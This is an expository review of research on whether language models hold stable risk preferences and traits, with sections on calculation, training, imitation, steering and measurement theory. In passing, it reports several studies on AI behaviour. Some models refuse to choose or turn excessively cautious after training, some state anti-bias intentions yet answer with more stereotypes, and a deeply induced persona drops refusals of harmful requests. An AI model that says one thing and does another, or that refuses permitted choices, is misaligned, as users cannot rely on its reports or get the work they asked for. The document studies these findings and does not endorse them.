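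Behaviour has to be stable before anything can predict it. The correction for measurement error used earlier for people gives a rough ceiling on the correlation between models' answers and their behaviour. For honesty, the models' answers correlated at 0.81 between the two kinds of session and their behaviour at 0.45, so the ceiling is about √(0.81 × 0.45), or 0.60. The observed correlation of 0.53 is not far below it. For the card game, the figures were 0.23 and 0.41, which give a ceiling of about 0.31, so the specific questions predicted risk-taking weakly even after allowing for measurement error.

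Even when a behaviour is stable, a model's stated intentions may not predict it accurately. Implicit bias was the most stable of the four behaviours, but models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this reversal because people sometimes show it too.

Giving the models personas made their answers more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations, but it did not restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. Their correlations were 0.65 and 0.66 without personas and somewhat lower with them.

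All these correlations compare a model with itself under different settings, so they could be high even if every model gave the same answers and behaved the same way on average. Someone choosing between two models needs to know whether the one that describes itself as more cautious also behaves more cautiously than the other. The best evidence on that question is Contreras's average correlation of 0.09.

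## Where stable answers come from

A model can give the same answer hundreds of times in one task and still behave quite differently in the next. How far a steady answer extends probably depends on what produces it. Suppose a model always prefers an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing to 9 sure tokens. It could arrive at that answer in at least four ways, and each predicts something different when the task changes:

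- Calculation. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, and 10 is more than 9. The model should switch to the sure tokens if the chance of winning falls to 40%, but it shouldn't care whose tokens they are.
- A rule from post-training, such as being bold in games and careful with people's money. Replacing the tokens with a pension should then matter more than a small change in the odds.
- Imitation. The model does what it thinks people do, so a report that most people choose otherwise should change its answer.
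- An internal valuation, meaning activity inside the model that represents how good an option is and that many tasks draw on. Altering that activity should change the model's choices in all of those tasks.

These can also combine. Post-training might teach a model to calculate, for example.

### Calculating the average payoff

OpenAI's models became more stable and more risk-neutral over the same generations, and Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that a growing tendency to maximise the average payoff explains both changes. If so, the models' stability doesn't show that they have any settled attitude to risk.

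Some of the evidence comes from older models, whose certainty equivalents were closer to 10 tokens when all eleven offers appeared together and when the models explained their thinking before answering. Both conditions make the calculation easier. The result from showing the offers together is weak evidence, though, because the offers run from 5 to 15 tokens, with 10 in the middle, so a model that switched halfway down the list without calculating anything would also look risk-neutral. Offers from 2 to 12 tokens would show which explanation is right. The result from having models explain their thinking doesn't have this problem.

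Mikaelson and colleagues then had two other language models classify 13,538 explanations from the realistic scenarios, all for choices of the option with the lower average payoff. Neither classifier was told which model had written an explanation. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 often left out the calculation, but every other older model stated an average payoff in at least 93% of these explanations. Outside the GLM family, miscalculation accounted for at most 5% of any model's lower-average choices.

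The older models may therefore have struggled with the sum only when they had to answer immediately, and newer models may differ mainly in that they act on the result. This assumes that the explanations reflect how the models chose, but a model could pick an option first and add the sum to its explanation afterwards.

Calculation can't be the whole explanation even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which became more cautious as the amounts of money grew, even though the prompt stated the average payoff. In 82 explanations, 74 of them about the pension fund, models calculated a different quantity, such as the fund's expected value after ten years or its expected log utility. A model can't determine by arithmetic alone which of these quantities should decide its choice.

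### One rule at a time

Models were risk-averse in the scenarios with stated consequences, such as a bridge closing, but barely reacted to rewording. Averaging payoffs therefore can't be the only source of stability. On the scale of the token game, rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 0.2 to 1.2 tokens in these scenarios and by 3 to 4.8 tokens in the open-ended ones, which stated no such consequence.

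Mikaelson and colleagues therefore revised their hypothesis and now attribute stability to having a single rule to apply, such as maximising the average or never letting the bridge close.

This also fits Claude Opus 5, the least stable of the four leading models in the token game. In its published answers about the pension fund, it weighs the higher average against duties and indirect effects, and reaches different conclusions on different occasions.

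The evidence for the revised hypothesis is still thin, since there are only three scenarios of each kind. In some open-ended scenarios, including the choice of a crop during a drought, most of the change in the model's answers came from adding one sentence, which told the model that its goal was to maximise the quantity in question. This sentence selects a rule, as the hypothesis requires, but it is also an instruction, and a model that follows an instruction isn't being unstable. Without that sentence, the answers in the open-ended scenarios might look much steadier.

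The bridge scenario doesn't prove that the model follows a rule, either. If closing the bridge is bad enough, a model that weighs harms against benefits will also refuse a 50% chance of it, however the choice is worded. But that model should accept a one-in-a-million chance of closure in return for a large gain, while a model that treats the limit as absolute should still refuse. The study couldn't test this because all its gambles had even odds.

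### How training sets the attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster showed that training can install an attitude to risk directly. They took Llama 3.1 (8B) and chose a target level of risk aversion, β*. For each pair of portfolios, they worked out how far apart the scores of the answers "A" and "B" would be if the model had that level:

target gap = κ(Δμ − β*ΔR).

Here Δμ is the difference in expected return, ΔR is the difference in μ² + σ², and κ sets how strongly the model responds. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference between the actual gap and the target.

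On portfolios that weren't in the training data, the model with a target risk-aversion coefficient (β) of 0.0001 had an estimated β of 0.000087, and the one with a target of 0.0045 had an estimated β of 0.00456. Each estimate is about four standard errors from its target, so the paper is wrong that both targets lie within the 95% intervals, but errors this small would hardly ever change a choice. The difference between the two trained models is large enough to change choices. For example, if offered a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 45%, the nearly risk-neutral model should take the riskier portfolio and the other the safer one. Training made both models less risk-averse than the untrained model, whose β was 0.0091, although the paper calls the second model more risk-averse.

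Training also weakened the habit of answering by position. The score for splitting choices evenly between identical portfolios rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both versions. When the list included a third, worse portfolio, the score for ignoring it rose from 0.920 to 0.948 in the nearly neutral version but fell to 0.800 in the other. Even there, the third portfolio's effect is small relative to the preference, because the trained models respond to the portfolios roughly 20 times as strongly as before training.

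So training alone can produce a steady, orderly preference. But the new portfolios appeared in the same kind of question as the old ones, so this experiment can't show whether the attitude would carry over to the bomb task or a pension scenario.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested new kinds of question. They trained six small models on choices between lotteries, where one of six utility formulas determined the choices. The better of their two training methods, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the formula's choice relative to the alternative. The trained models then agreed with the formula on 85% to 98% of new lotteries. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt instead of training the models didn't work.

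The researchers also gave some of the trained models a questionnaire about risk in five areas of life. The models' attitudes to financial risk differed clearly according to the formula they had learned, but their attitudes to ethical, health, recreational and social risks differed much less. One would expect this pattern if the models had learned a rule from the lotteries, but not if they had acquired a general taste for risk.

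Wang, Li and Chen also compared models at different stages of training. They fitted a range of utility formulas to each model's lottery choices and checked how well the best one predicted new choices. In a separate test, the models answered a 13-item questionnaire about financial risk after a prompt that encouraged either caution or boldness. Higher scores mean more risk-taking.

| Model | New choices predicted | Score, cautious prompt | Score, bold prompt |
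|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), pretrained only | 69.6% | 21.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) Instruct | 93.9% | 14.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), pretrained only | 74.9% | 17.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) Instruct | 82.7% | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math (7B) | 73.7% | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama (8B) | 60.1% | 21.5 | 31.4 |

In both families, the version trained to follow instructions made choices that fitted a formula better, but prompts also shifted its choices more. The gap between the cautious and bold prompts was about 10 points for the pretrained Llama and 27 for the Instruct version. Post-training can therefore make a model's default choices more orderly and also easier for a user to change.

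The paper's sample can't support its other conclusion, that models trained on people's preferences between answers fit any utility formula poorly. Of the last two models in the table, one is specialised in mathematics and the other learned from another model's written reasoning. But Meta and Alibaba did use preference data to train the Instruct models, which fitted best. A low score is also hard to interpret, because random answers lower it just as much as a complicated preference would.

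Training can change a model's attitude to risk without mentioning risk. Ouyang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The original model mostly answered that it was risk-neutral, while the version trained on all three qualities answered that it was risk-averse 98% of the time. This version also invested less, and telling it to seek risk didn't easily reverse the change.

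The size of the change in attitude to risk is less clear. In one task, the model could stake part of $10 on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. Such a bet gains nothing on average, so a risk-neutral model may stake any amount and a very slightly cautious one should stake nothing. A large drop in the stake may therefore reflect a small change in attitude. The model might also have resisted instructions because the extra training made it worse at following instructions of any kind.

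Ouyang and colleagues also had the models read companies' earnings calls and forecast investment. The average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.050 after training on harmlessness alone and 0.001 after training on all three qualities. The researchers interpret this drop as excessive caution. But a forecast isn't a choice. The scores of the model trained on all three qualities also no longer predicted what companies did, so that model may have stopped making useful judgements.

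More post-training doesn't make every model more cautious. Most of the newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested are closer to risk neutrality than their predecessors, while Opus 5 is markedly risk-averse and Opus 5.5 often refuses to choose. The behavior that post-training rewards presumably matters more than the amount of training, but developers don't publish enough detail to check.

### Copying what people do

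Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, to study imitation without the influence of famous experiments. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 (72B) that the currencies had equal value but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Each model then chose between a sure amount in one of the currencies and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

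The models tended to take the sure amount when it was in the currency people preferred. When the sure amount was 10 units, equal to the lottery's value, the models lost nothing by copying people's preference, and that preference swayed their choice in 37.5% of sessions. When the sure amount was 5 units, half the lottery's value, people's preference still swayed their choice in 17% of sessions.

In another version, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would choose that if the currencies had equal value, so the choice isn't evidence that people like Tenits more. The models copied the choice about as strongly as before, and in its explanations GPT-4o always inferred that people preferred Tenits. Yechiam and Tarabeih consider this illogical. However, the prompt introduced the examples with a statement that people treat the two currencies differently, and a human reader might well draw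 the same conclusion from that.

The researchers also studied loss aversion, measured by λ, the factor by which a chooser multiplies losses when comparing them with gains. The models accepted or rejected coin tosses that would win $6 or lose between $2 and $10. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no other information, 1.79 after it read the abstract of a paper that reported an average of 1.96 in people, and 1.04 after it read one that reported 1.07. Qwen's λ moved in the same direction but much less.

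This is weaker evidence of imitation than the currency experiment, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract. A model that obeyed would have had little to base its answers on except how people behaved. A related experiment without that instruction described how people in an invented study had responded to the same kind of bets, and the models again followed them. Whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583 made almost no difference.

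In a follow-up, GPT-4o answered about all the bets together instead of one at a time, and the reported behaviour swayed it only where the possible gain and loss were equal. Showing the options together also brought older models closer to risk neutrality in the token game. Perhaps imitation matters most where calculation is difficult or leaves a tie. If so, it could easily go undetected in the token game, because a model that calculates would rely on imitation only when offered exactly 10 tokens.

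This evidence covers only text in the prompt, and both models date from 2024. It is harder to test whether models also copy people they read about in training. But a model that follows whichever report is in its prompt will look stable only until it is given a new one.

### Looking for a shared valuation inside the model

Agreement between tasks could come from any of these sources, so researchers have also looked at the models' internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. They can look for a direction, which is a pattern of changes to those numbers that goes with riskier choices. They can then use a method called steering, in which they add that direction while the model is running to see whether its choices change.

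*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (2025) compares the directions that two elicitation methods produce in Gemma 2 (9B). One method used certainty equivalents, and the other, Markov chain Monte Carlo, used a chain of choices in which the model compared each chosen option with a new one. The two directions had a correlation of −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41, near the end of the model.

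The directions could converge because both methods draw on a single valuation, or because both tasks end with the model preparing an answer about a gamble. Some agreement is expected anyway, since the researchers matched both sets of choices to the same recorded activity. Even at layer 41, the correlation is 0.64, which means more than half of the variation is not shared.

A tougher test is to steer a model's choices on one task with a direction taken from another. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) does this with a slot machine, an investment choice and a mystery wheel. In a Gemma model, the three tasks' directions for bolder betting overlapped, with cosines between 0.43 and 0.67, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The slot machine and investment directions each shifted choices on the other task as predicted, but they mostly failed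 to shift choices on the mystery wheel, where the model was already betting close to the maximum. In a Llama model, two of the three directions shifted choices the wrong way even on the tasks they came from.

One result from the Gemma model complicates the idea of a shared valuation. When the researchers steered the model along a common direction derived from all three tasks, it took more risk with investments but less with the slot machine. Two tasks can therefore depend on the same internal activity even when the model treats risk differently in each.

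*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) looks for a valuation outside gambling. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices that Gemma 3 (27B) and Qwen 3.5 (122B) made between pairs of tasks, then trained a linear formula to predict these utilities from the models' internal activity at the end of each task's description. They tested the formula on other tasks and contexts and used it to steer the models' choices. When the model took on an evil persona, the formula's output changed sign. This suggests that the activity reflects how the model currently rates a task and not just what the task is about. But if the rating depends on the persona, a shared valuation can produce consistent choices across tasks under one persona and different choices under another.

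Nobody seems to have tested whether the same direction in a model's activations changes its answers to a price list, a bomb task and a pension scenario. Researchers outside the labs could run this test only on models with open weights, which excludes most of the models with the steadiest answers.

### Does the source matter?

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the stability of newer models might be "an artifact" of how they calculate rather than evidence of a deep attitude to risk. The distinction is reasonable, but a habit of maximising the average payoff still counts as a preference, and it isn't an artifact of elicitation, because it survives most changes of method.

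It is more reasonable to call a preference the model's own if it comes from training than if it comes from a prompt. One could object that a trained preference still belongs to the trainer, since Buchanan and Foster describe training as a way for a person to install their own attitude to risk in a model that acts for them. An investment adviser can follow a cautious client's wishes without becoming cautious, and may still gamble with her own savings. This comparison fits an instruction in the prompt, which a later prompt can remove, better than it fits training, because the model has no savings of its own and no other set of weights to go back to.

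People don't choose where their preferences come from, either. Someone whose parents taught her to save still prefers saving, and most people would count the preference as hers. She can reflect on her upbringing and reject it, while a developer can change a model's β from 0.0091 to 0.0001 without the model having any say. This difference would matter for deciding whose interests a choice serves, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the disposition before the developer changes it.

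The objection to calculated preferences is harder to answer, because a model may only be averaging the numbers in the prompt, whereas a chooser with a preference about outcomes should respond to what the outcomes are worth. Mikaelson and colleagues observe that several leading models treat the amount of a good as if it were its value, whatever the good is. A risk-neutral chooser would do the same with small amounts of money, so we can't tell from the model's choices whether it is valuing the money or only averaging the numbers.

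It would help to change the token game so that the model can use at most 12 tokens. The 50% chance of 20 tokens would then yield an average of only 6 usable tokens, so a risk-neutral chooser who cares about using the tokens should take the guaranteed 9. If the model still gambles, its stable disposition is to pick the option whose printed numbers have the larger average, and it could make the same mistake with crops or years of life.

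## How much consistency makes a trait

A model that always picks the option with the larger printed average has a stable disposition, but that disposition may appear only in questions that print the numbers. A trait has to appear more widely, differ from model to model and predict behaviour outside the test. Psychologists check such claims in steps, starting with the easiest, which is whether scores stay stable between sessions. Scores that change at random can't agree with another measure or predict anything.

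### Five checks

The first test of a trait is whether the model repeats its answers. A model that chooses 9 guaranteed tokens over a gamble half the time may just be close to indifferent between them, which testing other amounts would reveal. If it also splits about evenly at 5 and 15 tokens, the task has not detected a disposition. Perfect repeatability can also be uninformative, because a model that refuses every time never varies. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) therefore leaves the spread of a model's answers undefined, instead of setting it to zero, when fewer than two of ten runs produce a valid answer.

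A score should also stay about the same when the question is asked in an equivalent form. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. The models' answers were fairly steady when the researchers rephrased an item or ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon, but much less steady when they reversed the answer scale. When answers depend on the form of the question, the score reflects both the model and the form, and a researcher who used only one form would attribute it entirely to the model.

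Convergent validity requires agreement between different methods, such as a price list and the bomb task. Failure here is harder to interpret, because one method may be bad, the utility formula that links the two may be wrong, or the disposition may be real but confined to one kind of task. People's scores often fail this check too, and not only for risk. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis in which people's descriptions of their self-control had an average correlation of only 0.10 with their performance on tasks that should require it. This doesn't mean that self-control doesn't exist, but one of these measures can't substitute for the other.

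Agreement can also have the wrong source. Two risk tasks might rank models in the same order only because both require arithmetic. If x and y are the scores on the two tasks and z is arithmetic skill, the correlation that remains after allowing for arithmetic is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose the tasks correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.7 with arithmetic. Controlling for arithmetic leaves a correlation of (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or 0.02, so arithmetic could explain almost all the agreement. But this correction can remove too much, because maximising the average payoff is itself an attitude to risk, and a model needs arithmetic to do it. A cleaner method is to ask for the average payoff in a separate question and then compare the choices of the models that get it right.

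Refusal and agreeableness need similar checks. A model that refuses most gambles may look bold or cautious based on the few it accepts, so researchers should report refusals as a separate outcome. Agreeableness, the tendency to go along with the user, can look like caution when the user sounds worried. Researchers can check for this by having a nervous user and an eager user each ask the model what it would choose for itself. If the model takes the guaranteed tokens for one and gambles for the other, the test has measured how it adapts to users.

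Jung and colleagues found that models' scores on different questionnaires were correlated in the ways human research predicts. Models with higher sexism scores, for example, also had higher racism scores. But a habit of giving the socially acceptable answer would produce the same correlations. To check the scores against behaviour, they had the models write reference letters for men and women and recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users. Models that scored as less prejudiced tended, if anything, to show more bias in these tasks.

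A questionnaire score may fail to predict a model's behaviour because the behaviour is itself unstable, or because a reference letter is the wrong place to look for the attitude being measured. If the behaviour is stable and could reasonably be expected to reflect the attitude, failure means that the score mainly describes how the model answers tests. A successful prediction is evidence of a trait only if it holds when the questionnaire and the behaviour are in separate conversations, since Kocielnik and colleagues found that a questionnaire can change the behaviour that follows it.

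### Splitting up the variation

Most scores pass these checks only to some degree. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, expresses the degree as a number. Suppose a researcher tests every model in every combination of several formats and several contexts. Four sources of variation affect how the models rank:

- V_model: some models are more cautious than others on average;
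- V_model×format: a format makes some models look more cautious and others bolder;
- V_model×context: a context does the same;
- V_residual: chance, and quirks of one model in one particular combination.

If each model's score is its average over n_f formats and n_c contexts, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models is

G = V_model / (V_model + V_model×format/n_f + V_model×context/n_c + V_residual/(n_f n_c)).

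If the variances are 4, 2, 6 and 2, in that order, one format and one context give a ratio of 4/14, or 0.29. Four of each give 4/6.125, or 0.65. The table compares ways to allocate sixteen prompts.

| Formats | Contexts | G |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.68 |

Contexts cause the most disagreement in this example, so adding contexts helps more than adding formats. Repeating one prompt a hundred times hardly helps. Even if the whole residual were chance, G would rise only to 4/12, or 0.33.

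*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) applies the same method to brand recommendations, to find out whether an audit needs more repetitions or more models. The audit compares prompts instead of models, so disagreement between models about the prompts counts as error.

G concerns only the ranking. If a format makes every model two tokens more cautious, the order stays the same and G doesn't change. But such shifts also count as error if we need the actual level, for example to know whether a model will give up 10% of the average payoff. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calls these two kinds of reliability relative and absolute. The two can differ a lot. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of model explained 41% of the variance in originality and the choice of prompt explained 36%. If the remaining 23% is all interaction and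 chance, one prompt has a relative reliability of 41/64, or 0.64, but an absolute reliability of only 0.41.

A dependable average can still predict single cases poorly. In the example with four formats and four contexts, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is truly the more cautious on average about 80% of the time, assuming bell-curve distributions. But in one new format and context, it makes the more cautious choice only about 64% of the time. Averaging reduces the effect of the interactions on the score, but in any single new case they and the residual still make up 10 of the 14 units of variance. Even a perfect average over unlimited prompts would correlate at only √(4/14), or 0.53, with the answer to one new prompt.

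### Identical models, related models and the choice of prompts

G also depends on which models the researcher compares. Suppose the error variance of the averages is 1. If the models' real attitudes have a variance of 9, G is 0.9. If their attitudes have a variance of 0.25, G is 0.2, even though the test is just as precise. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) uses this point to explain why some of psychology's most dependable experiments are bad at ranking people. In the Stroop task, for example, people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. This effect appears in study after study, but it is much the same size in everyone, so it can't be used to tell people apart.

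If every model is risk-neutral, V_model is zero and so is G, however many prompts the researcher uses. Two tasks also can't correlate across models, because the models don't differ. Yet anyone could predict what each model will do with a new gamble. Risk neutrality would be a disposition that the models share, just as nearly all people walk on two legs. Adding people or older models to the sample would produce a correlation, but mostly because the groups differ. A better test of a shared disposition is to predict each model's choices and count the errors.

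Studies of models also have much smaller samples than studies of people, and many of the models are related. Four companies made 16 of the 17 models that Jung and colleagues tested. With 17 unrelated models, a correlation has to reach 0.48 to pass the usual significance test. If each company's models were identical, there would effectively be only five models, and the correlation would have to reach 0.88. Models from the same company do differ, so the proper threshold is somewhere in between. Repeating the analysis without each company's models in turn would show whether a result depends on one company.

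It isn't clear what a representative sample of models would be. Jung and colleagues treat each model as one individual and avoid factor analysis, which needs a proper sample. Other researchers have enlarged their samples by giving a model many personas, but the results may depend on the personas they picked.

The choice of formats matters just as much, because averaging removes only the effects of what the researcher varies. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), prompts count as samples of one question only if they have the same task, answer format and level of reasoning, among other things. Averaging over fifty rewordings of a price list reduces the effects of wording, but the researcher needs other tasks to average out the effects of using a price list.

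A bare question is itself a context, though an easily overlooked one, and it is unusual for a model used mostly in long conversations. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) added a little uninformative text to a task in which models choose a pronoun. The link between the models' choices and gender stereotypes weakened or disappeared, and the pronoun of an unrelated person became one of the best predictors of the answer.

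### The person-situation debate

Psychologists argued for decades over how to interpret behaviour that changes with the situation. *‘…What God and the Angels Know of us?’*, an article on medical law, recounts an early study of honesty in 8,000 schoolchildren, in which those who readily inflated their written test scores did not reliably cheat on a puzzle. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes a study published in 1929 by Theodore Newcomb, who recorded how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp and found an average correlation between situations of about 0.14. Mischel argued from such findings in a 1968 book that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong places. Many colleagues took this as an attack on the whole idea of personality.

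The most common reply was that single acts are noisy, so researchers should average over many. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, had 42 students report their feelings and activities twice a day for six weeks, when a watch alarm went off at random times. Students' average good mood at work correlated at 0.77 with their average good mood in their free time, after correction for measurement error. The estimated correlation between one random moment at work and one in free time was 0.11.

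These figures describe the same students. Averaging n moments of each kind turns a correlation of r into

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

and with 28 moments, 0.11 becomes about 0.78. Averaging can't create consistency where there is none, though. How sociable students felt at work had a correlation of 0.01 with how sociable they felt in their free time, even after averaging. The random alarms are worth copying, because they gave Diener and Larsen a fair sample of the students' lives. A researcher could likewise draw contexts at random from users' real conversations with a model, but would need a separate sample of rare situations, such as a tiny chance of a disaster.

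Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, accept that averages of a person's behaviour are useful but compare them to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles doesn't explain how the weather changes from day to day. In their view, part of the variation in a person's behaviour is itself a stable pattern of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". Someone who bullies subordinates and flatters superiors may be as aggressive on average as someone who does the opposite, but the two have different patterns.

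They tested this at another summer camp, where observers followed each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded behaviour in five situations, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult, and measured how far each child departed from the average for that situation. To measure the stability of these departures, they correlated each child's pattern on one set of occasions with the same child's pattern on another. One child was far more verbally aggressive than others after an adult's warning but less so when another child made a friendly approach, and this pattern had a stability of 0.89. The stabilities would average zero if the departures were only noise, but they averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk, so the patterns were real but often weak.

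A fixed pattern of response to situations is a weaker standard than a trait, and it suits models that treat a pension differently from a game. In the formula for G, V_model×context is error, but here it is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Take the same variances and test the models in one known context with four formats. The dependability of the scores for that context is

(4 + 6) / (4 + 6 + 2/4 + 2/4) = 0.91.

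These scores correlate at 0.81 with answers in a new format in the same context. The average over four formats and four contexts correlates at only 0.43 with answers in a new format and a new context.

A pattern, like a fitted utility, has to be tested on new cases, so researchers have to define the kinds of situation in advance. The categories at the summer camp came from how children and staff described one another. For a model, the claim might be that it gives up 10% of the average payoff for certainty when other people's pensions are at stake, but nothing in games. That claim should hold for pension funds and games that weren't in the original test.

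The situations also have to differ in something relevant to the choice. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that people are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. A model might respond just as regularly to the position of an option, but that would still be an artifact of how the question was asked.

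Whole trait theory, which also came out of the debate, defines a trait as the distribution of a person's momentary states, according to *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*. By this definition, a model that is usually risk-neutral but sometimes extremely cautious would differ from one that is always slightly cautious, even if their averages match. The difference would matter to someone relying on a model for a single important decision.

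### What bears the trait

When a person is tested, it is obvious whose scores they are. It is less obvious with a language model, which can hold thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask what, if anything, would be a mind in this case. Their candidates include the model (defined by its weights and architecture), a single conversation, and a persona (a stable character with recognisable values). These are also candidates for what has a preference, though a preference doesn't require a mind.

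In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues argued that models play roles. On this view, as Beckmann and Butlin present it, a pretrained model can produce a vast range of characters, and the context determines which one appears. A cautious answer then reveals as little about the model as an actor's jealous lines in *Othello* reveal about the actor, because the same model will gamble if prompted to play a reckless trader.

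Critics agree that models play characters but deny that those characters are all equally shallow and short-lived. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the rest. Beckmann and Butlin also cite an experiment in which Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. In Gemma 2 (27B), four directions captured 70% of the variation between the roles, though it took nineteen in Llama 3.3 (70B). In all three models, the main direction ran from assistant-like roles, such as librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon.

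In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 (32B) a conversation in which the model had drifted into a character that claimed to be conscious. They asked it ten times who it was, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then took the internal activity stored from its earlier replies and shifted it towards the assistant character, leaving the text of the conversation unchanged. The model now called itself a "language model" all ten times. The character therefore depends partly on internal activity that carries over from earlier replies. This result is preliminary, since it comes from one model and one conversation, and it doesn't show that the character has stable preferences.

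A model can also adopt a character more or less deeply. Beckmann and Butlin report that an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort character does not. A similar test would work for attitudes to risk. If a model playing a reckless gambler still advises a user to protect her pension, the caution probably belongs to the assistant rather than the role.

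Ajayi and colleagues connect this dispute to coherence, because a character that is more than role-play should have stable values across situations. Their models often failed to favour a slightly better option. Role-play could explain this, but so could an inconsistent assistant whose character never changed. Distinguishing the two would take a test that tracks which character is active as well as what the models choose.

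When comparing models, it is natural to attribute traits to the weights, because they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers objects, in Beckmann and Butlin's summary, that the same model behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent character. This is a serious problem for treating the weights as a mind, but less so for saying they have dispositions, because a disposition can be conditional. For example, the same weights can produce a cautious assistant by default and a reckless trader when asked for one.

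The contexts in a test determine what a trait can be attributed to. If a model's caution persists across new conversations but only in the default character, it belongs to the assistant. If it also persists across other characters and system prompts, it belongs to the weights. If a user talks the model into being cautious and the caution disappears in a new session, it belongs to that conversation. Products that switch between models need even more testing, because the weights can change partway through a conversation.

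### Four labels

Four labels cover the range from a habit of answering "A" to a general trait. Each requires its own evidence as well as the evidence for the labels above it.

| Label | Evidence required | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Response pattern | The model keeps giving the same answer to the same prompt | Answers to that prompt |
| Local preference | The choice survives rewording and swapped options, and responds when an option gets better or worse | New choices in the same task and setting |
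| Conditional disposition | The model responds in a fixed way to each kind of situation, and more than one method shows it | New cases of the same kinds |
| General trait | Models differ, keep roughly the same order across methods and settings, and behave accordingly outside the test | How a model compares with others in new settings, on average |

A model that takes 9 sure tokens over the gamble every time it sees one particular prompt has a response pattern. It has a local preference if it still takes the 9 tokens after the researcher swaps and rewords the options, but gambles when the sure amount falls to 7. It has a conditional disposition if it is cautious with pensions and risk-neutral in games, whether the researcher uses price lists or single choices. To have a general trait, it would also have to be more cautious than most other models in most settings and, for instance, keep a larger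 reserve when it manages a real budget. For the last three, the researcher also has to rule out arithmetic mistakes, refusals and agreeableness as explanations.

No value of G separates one label from the next, because the consistency someone needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. A G of 0.65 may be enough for choosing which models to study further, but a pension fund choosing a model to manage its money would want stronger evidence from its own setting. If all models are equally risk-neutral, "shared disposition" describes them better than "general trait", however widely the risk-neutrality holds. A full description also includes what has the disposition and where it applies, such as "a conditional disposition of the default assistant, for gambles with even odds".
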